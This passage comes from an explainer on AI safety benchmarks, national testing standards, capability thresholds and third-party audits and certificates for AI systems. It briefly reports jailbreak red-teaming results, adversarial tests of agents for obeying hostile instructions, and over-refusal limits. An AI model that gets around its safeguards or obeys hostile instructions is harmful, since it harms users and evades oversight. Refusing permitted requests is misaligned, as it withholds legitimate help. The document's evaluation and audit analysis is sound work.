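AILuminate also grades each hazard separately, which matters because an overall grade can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the reference rate is 1% for every hazard. A chatbot that gives 60 violating replies about self-harm and none about anything else has an overall rate of 0.5%, so its overall grade is Very Good. But it fails on 6% of the self-harm prompts, so its grade for that hazard is Poor. A school choosing a chatbot for teenagers should look at the self-harm grade.

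### Results and uptake of AILuminate

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists version 1.0 grades for 15 systems, all from 2024. Four were Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor, and none was Excellent. Mistral Large was Fair without an output filter and Good with one, so a grade applies to the whole system, not just the model inside it. MLCommons therefore doesn't let developers advertise a grade for a system whose instructions or filters have changed since the test.

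Version 1.1 added French in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). MLCommons now lists a Chinese version, but on the same page it describes Chinese as still in development. It has also released a draft benchmark, version 0.5, for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

The jailbreak tests fill an important gap, because a good grade on the ordinary test provides little assurance against a determined attacker. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models received Good or Very Good ratings from AILuminate under ordinary use, but that the safety of every model tested fell under jailbreak attempts. In an early study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of improvement.

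MLCommons has tested 109 models with its AILuminate benchmarks, according to its paper *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. It plans to offer developers practice tests and official tests, and to condense the results into a risk label for people who buy or approve AI systems. It is also encouraging organisations to use the grades when they assess suppliers.

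These are signs that developers take the benchmark seriously, but they don't show how many buyers rely on it. Google and Microsoft also make models that AILuminate grades, so they have an interest in how the label works. Ghosh and colleagues note that corporate sponsors could choose to have their systems included in the first results, and that there was no public comment period.

### China's fixed pass marks

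In China, providers of generative AI services that can shape public opinion have to file them with the authorities. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024) set out how to assess a service for this filing. It is a technical document from TC260, the cybersecurity committee of China's national standards agency.

A provider first has to write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and should update it every month. It needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks that concern discrimination or prohibited content, including political content, and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums total 1,130 questions, so the provider can decide which risks the other 870 cover.

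The service then has to pass three kinds of test:

- **Content.** The provider draws at least 1,000 questions at random and people check the replies. At least 90% of the replies must contain none of the 31 risks. The service must also reach 90% when software checks the replies.
- **Refusal.** From a separate bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, the provider draws at least 300. The model must refuse at least 95% of them.
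- **Over-refusal.** From another bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, the provider draws at least 300. The model may refuse no more than 5% of them.

With the smallest permitted samples, a model could therefore pass despite giving 100 unsafe replies out of 1,000, answering 15 questions it should refuse and refusing 15 it should answer.

The over-refusal test corrects a weakness in any suite that counts only unsafe replies. A chatbot that refused every request would get the top grade from AILuminate if the judges made no mistakes. MLCommons bars developers from tuning a chatbot to refuse whole topics from the hazard list, but its grading formula doesn't penalise unnecessary refusals. Under the Chinese rules, a chatbot that refused everything would pass the first two tests and fail the third.

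The hazard lists also reflect different values. Both cover hate or discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. But the Chinese list starts with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, and it includes harming the national image. A reply that criticises the Chinese government could be acceptable to AILuminate's judges but count as a violation in China. A provider can't avoid the problem by making its model refuse to discuss politics, because the questions the model should answer in the Chinese test must include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs".

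The 90% pass mark is also less strict than it looks. The provider writes the questions, and easier questions produce a higher pass rate. The provider may also carry out the assessment itself. There is no separate pass mark for each risk, so if 25 of the 1,000 sampled questions concern age discrimination, a model could fail all 25, answer the rest safely and pass with 97.5%.

### From technical document to national standard

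TC260-003 gained its influence through the filing procedure. It instructed providers filing a service to follow its methods and submit the assessment report, and it gave the authorities a reference for judging the service. Providers had to state whether they met each requirement and supply evidence. If they didn't meet a requirement, they had to explain why and describe how they planned to meet it later. If a provider did the assessment in-house, at least three people in positions of responsibility, including its legal representative, normally had to sign the report.

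The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China did not issue the formal national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), until 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. For 20 months, providers prepared their filings with a technical document that had not gone through the procedure for a national standard. Even the new standard is formally voluntary, as the "T" in its number indicates, but it too is meant to support filing.

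The 2025 standard kept the main figures from the 2024 document, although their status differs. The 90% pass mark for content is now a requirement in the body of the standard, while the sizes of the question banks and samples, and the 95% and 5% limits on refusals, appear in an appendix of reference methods. The limits on training data also stayed the same, so a provider must still reject a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". The 2025 standard dropped at least one number. Under the 2024 document, providers had to act against users who entered such content three times in a row or five times in a day, but now providers set the limit themselves.

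Research institutes, universities and companies drafted both documents. Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei's cloud business helped with each, and DeepSeek joined them for the second. As with AILuminate, some of the companies that face the test helped to write it. TC260-003 gives no reason for choosing 90%.

| | AILuminate 1.0 | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 12 categories | 31 risks |
| Who writes the questions | Suppliers to MLCommons | The provider |
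| Questions in the main test | 12,000 | At least 1,000 per check |
| Judge | Language models | People and software |
| Result | One of five grades | Pass or fail |
| Main threshold | Relative to the reference system | 90% safe replies |
| Limit on over-refusal | None | 5% |

A chatbot with a violation rate of 9% would pass the Chinese content test, while AILuminate would grade it Poor if the reference rate were 1%. The Chinese test isn't necessarily easier, because the provider's questions may be harder than MLCommons' prompts and there are more ways to break the Chinese rules.

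### Testing an application in its setting

AILuminate tests general-purpose chatbots, but many companies build language models into narrower products. A hospital might use a model to summarise patients' records. The worst error might then be leaving out an allergy, which test prompts about violent crime would not reveal.

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government agency IMDA, has concentrated on giving companies tools to test their own systems. Its AI Verify toolkit uses standard tests to check a system against internationally recognised principles. The foundation also helped develop AILuminate and has published a starter kit for testing applications built on language models for risks such as invented answers and leaks of confidential data.

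In 2025 the foundation and IMDA ran a pilot that paired companies using generative AI with specialist testing firms. The participants found that the risks worth testing depended heavily on the setting, and that companies seldom had suitable test data ready. They also found that checking only the final output was sometimes not enough. A tester of the hospital's tool, for instance, might need to see which records it retrieved before it wrote the summary. Language models were useful as judges, but people who knew the subject had to check their judgments.

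Testing in context gives the hospital better evidence about its own product than a general grade does. But another hospital may choose different records, judges and pass marks, so a patient can't compare the two hospitals' results. As with robustness, a supplier can combine a common test with its own tests.

### Capability thresholds

Developers of the most advanced models use a different kind of threshold in their own safety frameworks, which some US states now require them to publish. They test whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, so a high score is a sign of danger. If the model has the ability, or if they can't rule it out, they have to add safeguards before releasing the model or, in some cases, developing it further.

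The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could create unprecedented routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development as well. Google DeepMind uses a similar system of "critical capability levels".

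These thresholds describe abilities in words, so the developer has to decide what test result shows that a model has crossed one. Suppose novices complete 25% of a harmless practice task with only the internet and 40% with the model's help. The developer has to judge whether a 15-point gain on a practice task amounts to serious help with a real weapon.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, so it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution. Acting before the evidence is conclusive makes sense when the possible harm is so large. The decision also shows how much depends on the developer, which writes the threshold, runs many of the tests and interprets the results.

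A model can do well on an ordinary safety suite and still cross a capability threshold. If it knows a lot about dangerous viruses but refuses every question about them, it may earn an excellent grade. The developer still needs strong safeguards, because somebody may find a jailbreak or steal the model. TC260-003 has a similar gap between its tests and its warnings. Providers are asked to watch for AI that can deceive people, copy itself or help create biological weapons, but the document's list of 31 risks doesn't name any of these.

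### Whether safety suites agree

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which developers had used to evaluate the leading models as of March 2024. Kaiyom and colleagues combined five benchmarks into one suite and ran it on 24 models, so that at least those models would face the same tests.

Running the same tests does not guarantee a clear ranking. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, August 2026) compared five widely used suites on 26 small language models with up to 4 billion parameters. Four test for harmful replies, using between 100 and 21,318 prompts each, and the fifth is BBQ, the stereotype test. The comparison produced 741,312 results.

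The rankings varied a lot between suites. A small Gemma model did well on three of them, while a Llama model scored highest on another. Larger models were not consistently safer, and on one suite the two smallest versions of GPT-2 beat the larger ones. Some scores had little to do with safety. A DeepSeek model scored close to zero on BBQ because it often began its reply with a word such as "Okay" when the test expected the letter of an answer.

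The main problem was replies that were neither clearly harmful nor clear refusals, such as gibberish. Automated judges scored these 0.5 on a scale from 0 (harmful) to 1 (safe). On HarmBench, a suite of 400 harmful requests, the judge GPT-4o gave 0.5 to 55% of replies from a group of 16 models. On a set of 100 short and obviously unsafe requests, it gave that score to only 6%.

Two invented models show why this matters:

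| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies | 50% | 75% |
| Ambiguous replies | 50% | 0% |
| Harmful replies | 0% | 25% |
| Average score if ambiguous replies count as 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average score if they count as 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Average score if they count as 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The same replies can produce a tie or a win for either model, depending on how ambiguous replies are counted. Changing that rule moved a model by an average of 7.4 places out of 16 on HarmBench, but by less than one place on the short requests.

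The choice of judge also affected the scores. When Shaik and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a large Llama model, the two judges gave the same score to 75% of the HarmBench replies. Most of their disagreements were about whether a reply was ambiguous. They disagreed about whether a reply was harmful or safe in only 4% of cases.

Software trained on results from 20 of the models could predict which replies from the other six would be ambiguous, with about 80% accuracy on two suites. Ambiguous replies were more common when the model's output was less coherent or strayed from the question, so the suites partly measured how well a model could write. Ghosh and colleagues similarly found, in a small test with images, that some models seemed safe only because they had misunderstood the request.

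Shaik and colleagues recommend reporting the share of ambiguous replies and adjusting the average score:

adjusted score = average score × (1 − share of ambiguous replies)

Model A's adjusted score is 0.375 and Model B's is 0.75. Model A's lower score is a warning that half of its results are hard to interpret, but the scores would be a poor way to choose the safer model, since only Model B gave harmful replies. The researchers offer the formula as a diagnostic and do not claim it measures safety. Publishing the three percentages would be more informative.

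These results apply to small models. Shaik and colleagues note that larger models produced far fewer ambiguous replies on one of the suites. Their study did not test AILuminate or the Chinese standard.

Rankings can change for reasons other than ambiguity. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations, using 809 measures of how a chatbot affects its users. The order of the models changed with the benchmark, the user's age and the weight given to each measure. The automated judge agreed with most experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, so judging errors may explain some of the differences. But a parent and an employer could accept every one of the judge's labels and still rank the models differently, because they care about different harms.

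Laboratories that run deeper safety tests rarely use compatible procedures, as ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* points out. A common procedure would let one laboratory check another's result, but it would not determine how much a leak of private data should count against a model compared with bad medical advice. A suite that combines scores for the two should therefore publish its weights and let buyers change them.

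## How audits and certificates turn evidence into a statement others rely on

A bank buying loan-decision software usually can't run the developer's tests itself, so it relies on a statement from someone who has examined the evidence, such as an audit opinion or a certificate. Two of these statements can look equally reassuring even if one assessor spent months at the developer and the other mostly read its policies.

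Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article for IT auditors, takes a fictional product called SmartLoan-App as its example. A lender uses the software to approve loan applicants, reject them or refer them to staff, and to set interest rates. The EU AI Act classes this kind of credit scoring as high-risk, but standards bodies had not finished the formal standard for checking such systems when the article appeared. The article argues that auditors can do useful work without it.

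### The steps of an assurance engagement

An AI assurance engagement has much the same structure as an ordinary IT audit. For SmartLoan-App it might run like this:

1. **Claim.** The lender states what it wants others to believe, for example that version 3 does not wrongly reject women more often than men.
2. **Scope.** The lender and the auditor agree what the engagement covers, such as automatic decisions on personal loans between January and June.
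3. **Criteria.** They fix the rule for judging the claim. When the software re-scores past loans that customers repaid, the shares of women and men it would have rejected may differ by at most 3 percentage points.
4. **Access.** The auditor obtains the loan records, the software and time with the staff who run it.
5. **Procedures.** The auditor plans the work, such as recalculating the rejection rates and submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.
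6. **Evidence.** The auditor carries out the plan and records the results, including any that count against the claim.
7. **Opinion.** The auditor concludes whether the claim meets the criteria, and with what level of confidence.
8. **Expiry.** The report gives a date or an event, such as the release of version 4, after which nobody should rely on it.

A weakness at any step affects the opinion. If staff decide 40% of applications and the scope covers only automatic decisions, a favourable opinion provides no evidence about that 40%. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broad endorsement. Desai's firm sells AI assurance, but the warning applies to its own reports too.

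*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. It recommends that every finding list the conditions on which it depends and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds.

### Why the criteria come first

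Compact advises auditors to adapt their criteria to the system. For instance, an explanation matters more to someone refused a loan than to someone shown a film recommendation. The article acknowledges that this freedom can make audits inconsistent, and recommends that organisations start from recognised frameworks and disclose how they chose their criteria.

An auditor can reasonably adapt the criteria before seeing the results, but doing so afterwards is dangerous. Suppose SmartLoan-App approves 50% of men and 42% of women. The impact ratio is 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule. But the software also charges women 1.5 percentage points more interest than men with the same income and debts. An auditor who chose the criterion after seeing these results could defend either a favourable or an unfavourable opinion, and would have an incentive to favour the lender, which pays for the audit.

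More measures make the problem worse. If a poor system has a one-in-three chance of passing each of four unrelated tests, it has about an 80% chance of passing at least one, and the lender can base its claim on that one.

ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts, requires auditors to use suitable criteria that the report's readers can also consult. Without such criteria, an opinion that SmartLoan-App is "fair" would give readers little more than the auditor's general impression.

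### Limited and reasonable assurance

ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and words the conclusion negatively, stating that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the claim is wrong. US accountants call a limited assurance engagement a review, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Performing an attest engagement*. For reasonable assurance, which is a high but not absolute level, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state positively that the claim meets the criteria in all material respects.

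The extra work makes an auditor more likely to catch a false claim. Suppose the lender claims that staff review every application the software refers to them, but 5% of the files contain no review. An auditor who checks 25 random files has a 28% chance of finding nothing wrong. With 60 files, the chance falls to about 5%. ISAE 3000 doesn't prescribe these sample sizes, and an auditor seeking reasonable assurance would also examine how the lender makes sure the reviews happen.

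The level of assurance describes the auditor's confidence, not the quality of the system, so an auditor can be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues still expect published findings to be mostly favourable, because auditors usually work with the company and let it fix problems before they publish.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument that connects a top-level claim to the evidence for it. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power use a version called a safety case. A small one for SmartLoan-App could look like this:

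- **Top-level claim:** Version 3 does not wrongly reject women more often than men.
- **Supporting claim 1:** The error rates are close. The evidence is a test on 20,000 repaid loans, which found a gap of 2 percentage points.
- **Supporting claim 2:** The people in the test resemble today's applicants. The evidence is a comparison of their incomes, debts and ages.
- **Supporting claim 3:** The lender uses the version it tested. The evidence is a log of the version behind each decision.
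- **Argument:** If all three supporting claims are true, the test result should also hold for today's applicants.

A critic can now see a weakness in the argument. The 20,000 loans all went to people the lender had approved, and it has no repayment records for the people it turned away. If it used to reject creditworthy women, they are missing from the test. This gap is easy to miss in the test report, but here it clearly undermines supporting claim 2. The lender could respond by making small loans to a random sample of people it would normally reject, or it could narrow the top-level claim.

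An explicit argument can still be bad, especially if the people making it are already sure of the conclusion. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that its safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. An assurance case is therefore most useful when someone with access to the evidence looks for flaws in it.

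### Certifying a company and testing a system

ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, covers a company's processes, not the behaviour of its products. To be certified, a company must show that it has policies, responsibilities and procedures for managing AI, that it assesses risks and that it follows its own rules.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Compact welcomes it but calls it narrow because it does not cover the assurance of individual AI systems. Certification started before these requirements existed. According to Sensiba, an audit firm that was accredited in May 2025, the US accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024.

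A certified company can release a biased model without breaking any of its procedures:

1. The lender's policy requires a bias test before every release, and it appoints a manager to approve the result.
2. The manager decides to compare approval rates for men and women, but not for older and younger applicants.
3. After a documented discussion of the risks, the manager sets the minimum impact ratio at 0.70.
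4. The new model scores 0.72. The manager signs the form and the lender releases the model.
5. The certifier later picks this release as a sample, finds the policy, the test, the threshold and the signature, and confirms the certificate.

Women get loans at 72% of the rate for men, and nobody has checked what happens to older applicants. A demanding certifier might ask the manager to justify the 0.70 figure, but ISO/IEC 42001 contains no figure to replace it.

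The certificate is still useful because a company that records its tests and makes someone responsible for them can find and correct a bad threshold faster than a company that does neither.

### AIUC-1 and SOC 2

Many software buyers already ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses the supplier's controls over its information systems. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) sets the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 2 report assesses how well the controls worked over a period, often several months.

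SOC 2 was not designed for AI, but in October 2026 the AICPA proposed new points for auditors to consider, including prompt manipulation, poisoned training data and model monitoring. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the revised criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, with early adoption allowed.

AIUC-1 is a newer scheme for AI agents, launched in 2025 by a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultancy's sales listing, reports 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory controls and 65 optional ones.

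*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes an assessment that usually takes four to eight weeks. The vendor first decides which agents to include. AIUC then looks for gaps in the vendor's policies and safeguards and helps close them. Next it attacks the agents to see whether they leak data, invent answers, obey hostile instructions or use their tools unsafely. Finally, an audit firm such as Schellman, Sigman's employer, examines the evidence. Schellman says the tests include thousands of scenarios based on real incidents. AIUC issues the certificate and repeats the tests every quarter.

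This gives a buyer direct evidence about an agent's behaviour, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not. But the certificate has limits of its own, several of which Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, identifies:

- AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which tools and data the assessment covers.
- A vendor can meet some of the controls on safety and society with documents alone.
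- The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask separately for the latest quarterly results.

Zeltser is also concerned about conflicts of interest, because AIUC writes the scheme, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for the agents.

Quarterly testing is clearly better than annual testing, but an agent that changes every week will go through about a dozen versions between tests. A buyer could ask the vendor to run a subset of those tests before each update.

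In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organizations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents. It is in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. The pairing makes sense because the two assessments look for different failures. An accountant might find that former employees can still log in to the agent's database, while AIUC's testers might find that a customer can get the agent to reveal the database's contents.

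### What a buyer can conclude

Some vendors collect several of these documents. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI agents for auditors, has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate. Assuming that each result is favourable, a buyer can draw these conclusions:

| Document | What the buyer can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Test report | This version achieved this score on these tasks | Other tasks and later versions |
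| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company's system for managing AI meets the standard | Whether a particular product works well or fairly |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The controls worked as described during the period | Whether the AI gives good answers |
| AIUC-1 certificate | The agent in scope met the requirements at the annual audit | Other agents and later changes |
| Assurance case | These are the developer's reasons and evidence | Whether anyone independent has checked them |
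| Limited assurance opinion | The auditor found no sign that the claim was wrong | Problems that more work would have revealed |
| Reasonable assurance opinion | The auditor had enough evidence to support the claim | Anything outside the scope or the criteria |

Fieldguide's three documents cover the company, its information systems and its agents, so together they provide more assurance than three documents of the same kind would. An accounting firm would still want to check how often the agents make mistakes on its own clients' accounts.

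### Assurance levels for the most advanced developers

The developers of the most capable models pose a harder problem, because much of the risk lies in systems that outsiders never see. Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor can be right about the part it examined and still give a misleading picture of the company. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the public chatbot, while staff use a less restricted model internally.
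- The company loosens a filter or adds a tool after the audit.
- Two components are safe separately but dangerous together.
- The public service is secure, but the files containing the model are not, so a thief could run the model without its safeguards.

One proposal calls for auditors to assess the whole company and sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far an audit has gone. It describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

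| Level | Access | Time and cost | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | In three weeks, the auditor found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the systems' inner workings, samples of logs, safety documents and staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure |
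| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company has carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections as well | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

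The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of what the company says at face value and can't detect deliberate concealment. An AAL-2 auditor can discover that the company published only its best test results, but could miss a secret training run. An AAL-3 audit should expose most concealment, yet Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party would not rely on it when the stakes are very high. They suggest AAL-4 for purposes such as checking a safety agreement between the United States and China.

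They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with significant investment. They concede that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

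The levels would make it harder for a company to present three weeks of queries as a thorough inspection. But a single number combines access, duration and method, so it could hide gaps, such as an auditor having excellent access to the models and almost none to the staff. The right level also depends on what the reader needs to know. A government worried about stolen models needs an AAL-3 audit more than a hospital choosing a chatbot does.

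### A prototype tried on two systems

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a process for more ordinary systems and tried it out. PwC, an accounting firm, funded part of the research. The process has four components:

- a responsibility matrix, which sets out who should be involved at each stage, from the first idea to monitoring after launch
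- an interview protocol, with questions for leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and the people whom the system affects
- a maturity matrix, which rates both the process and the outcomes at each stage as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading
- a template for the final report, which includes recommendations.

The system as a whole then receives one of four grades. The lowest means that the assessor did not have enough access to judge the system. The others mean that the system falls short of baseline expectations, meets them, or meets best practice. Giving inadequate access its own grade is a good idea because it prevents a company from withholding data and presenting the lack of findings as a clean result.

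The researchers applied the process to two real systems. One was a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already abandoned. They interviewed four of the people who had worked on it. The other was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed seven people there.

The interviews revealed problems that a performance test would probably have missed. Leaders at the private firm wanted to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tagging tool was feasible. One of its designers described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the tool affected people further down the line but could not find out. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, so some knowledge about it had been lost. Kim and colleagues conclude that assurance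 may be most valuable early, when a company can still drop a bad idea cheaply.

They also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. Most found the process comprehensive and easy to learn. One thought it too high-level, another thought it less suited to general-purpose AI, and three thought assessors might reach different judgements or make other errors. One expert could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance.

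The trial supports the interviews much better than the rest of the process. The researchers collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system, so they did not test the half of the method that assesses outcomes. On their own scale, an engagement with so little access would arguably earn the lowest grade. They had also used the first system to help design the maturity matrix, and they interviewed nobody who needed housing. They describe the evidence as exploratory and call for longer studies of whether organisations act on the recommendations and whether their systems improve.

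### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. For each obligation, the auditor must reach a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments or negative, and the European Commission's detailed rules require reasonable assurance. However, the law defines some of the audit criteria only loosely.

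Some obligations, such as publishing a report by a certain date, are easy to check, but others are much vaguer. For example, platforms must assess "systemic risks", including those from their recommendation algorithms, and respond with measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". The Act does not specify how much a measure has to reduce a risk to count as effective.

Suppose a video platform's algorithm recommends self-harm videos to teenagers, and the platform introduces a filter. An auditor could judge the filter in at least three ways:

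- By procedure: the platform assessed the risk, recorded its decision and installed the filter. The conclusion is positive.
- By the platform's own benchmark: it aimed to cut such recommendations by 20% and cut them by 25%. The conclusion is again positive.
- By outcome: the auditor creates test accounts for imaginary teenagers, and one in 50 of the recommended videos still concerns self-harm. The auditor finds this unacceptable, so the conclusion is negative.

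All three auditors could be highly confident in their conclusions, because reasonable assurance concerns the evidence and not the choice of benchmark.

The Commission's rules encourage audits to converge in form, since every auditor uses the same three conclusions and level of assurance, but they do much less to make audits converge in substance. Platforms have to give auditors any benchmarks they use to monitor their own compliance, which makes it convenient for auditors to test each platform against its own benchmarks. If every auditor did this, their methods would match, but each platform would face a different test, and a platform with modest targets would find it easier to pass.

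The overall opinion doesn't help much with comparisons either. It is negative if the auditor reaches a negative conclusion on even one obligation, so a platform that fails one minor duty gets the same overall result as a platform that fails ten serious ones. Anyone comparing two platforms has to look at the conclusion on each obligation and the criteria each auditor used to reach it.

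## Who does the assessing: independence, access and competence

Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms choose and pay their own auditors. Vendors also pay for their ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certificates. Even an honest and capable auditor can write a misleading report if the company being audited controls the conditions of the work.

Suppose a company sells a mental-health chatbot for teenagers and hires a firm to assess it. The company could influence the result in four ways:

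- It could hire the firm with the mildest record, and drop it after a harsh report.
- It could limit the scope to typed conversations, although most teenagers talk to the chatbot aloud.
- It could let the firm send test messages but withhold the complaints it has received from parents.
- It could keep the report private if it disliked the findings.

### What counts as independent

Under ISO/IEC's definition, a firm that a company pays to assess it can count as a third party. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which a third party has no contract with the company it assesses, so the hired firm is a second party. The paper acknowledges that the distinction is not always clear and that people sometimes call both kinds of work an "independent audit". Anyone who reads that phrase should therefore find out who paid. The AI accord that developers signed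 at the White House in 2026 does not define independence, which Desai regards as a loophole.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors they chose. This is slightly overstated, because some governments also test models, though they usually need the developer's permission. In a talk summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence, said that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

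Whoever sets the scope also decides what kind of problem the assessor can find. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), a US non-profit, distinguishes measuring a harm against a defined benchmark from investigating it by several methods. A benchmark result is more likely to lead to action, such as keeping a product off the market, while an investigation can show that the usual measure is inadequate. For the chatbot, a benchmark might count how many replies to suicidal messages include a helpline number, but interviews might show that many teenagers stop typing as soon as the number appears.

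### A trial of auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an Indian state, and reported in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and sends a report to the factory and the regulator.

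The written rules were strict. Each audit team needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and had to renew its certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for an inaccurate report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. At that price, many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

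The researchers took 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These visits are called back-checks.
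4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because a very clean result would have looked suspicious. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from using different people.

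About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also lower at plants in the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the usual spread in readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If a plant still chose its auditor, a reputation for leniency would win business even with back-checks. An auditor could also take the higher fee and still accept a bribe if nobody checked the readings.

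### What carries over to AI

AI auditors also want their clients to come back, so they have the same conflict of interest. The trial is a reason not to rely on qualifications and rotation to solve it, because Gujarat already had both. It also suggests that buyers can check whether a vendor paid less for an audit than the tests should have cost. If so, the auditor probably left some of them out.

Back-checks could work even better for software than for industrial emissions. A plant's emissions vary from day to day, and the typical back-check took place ten days after the audit. A developer can keep an exact copy of the version the auditor examined, so a second team could run the same tests on the same system.

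Other parts of the trial are harder to copy. Gujarat had legal limits on pollution, so an auditor who wanted to please a plant had to report a false number. An auditor of AI systems can often please a client without lying by choosing a lenient criterion, and a back-check would then confirm the result.

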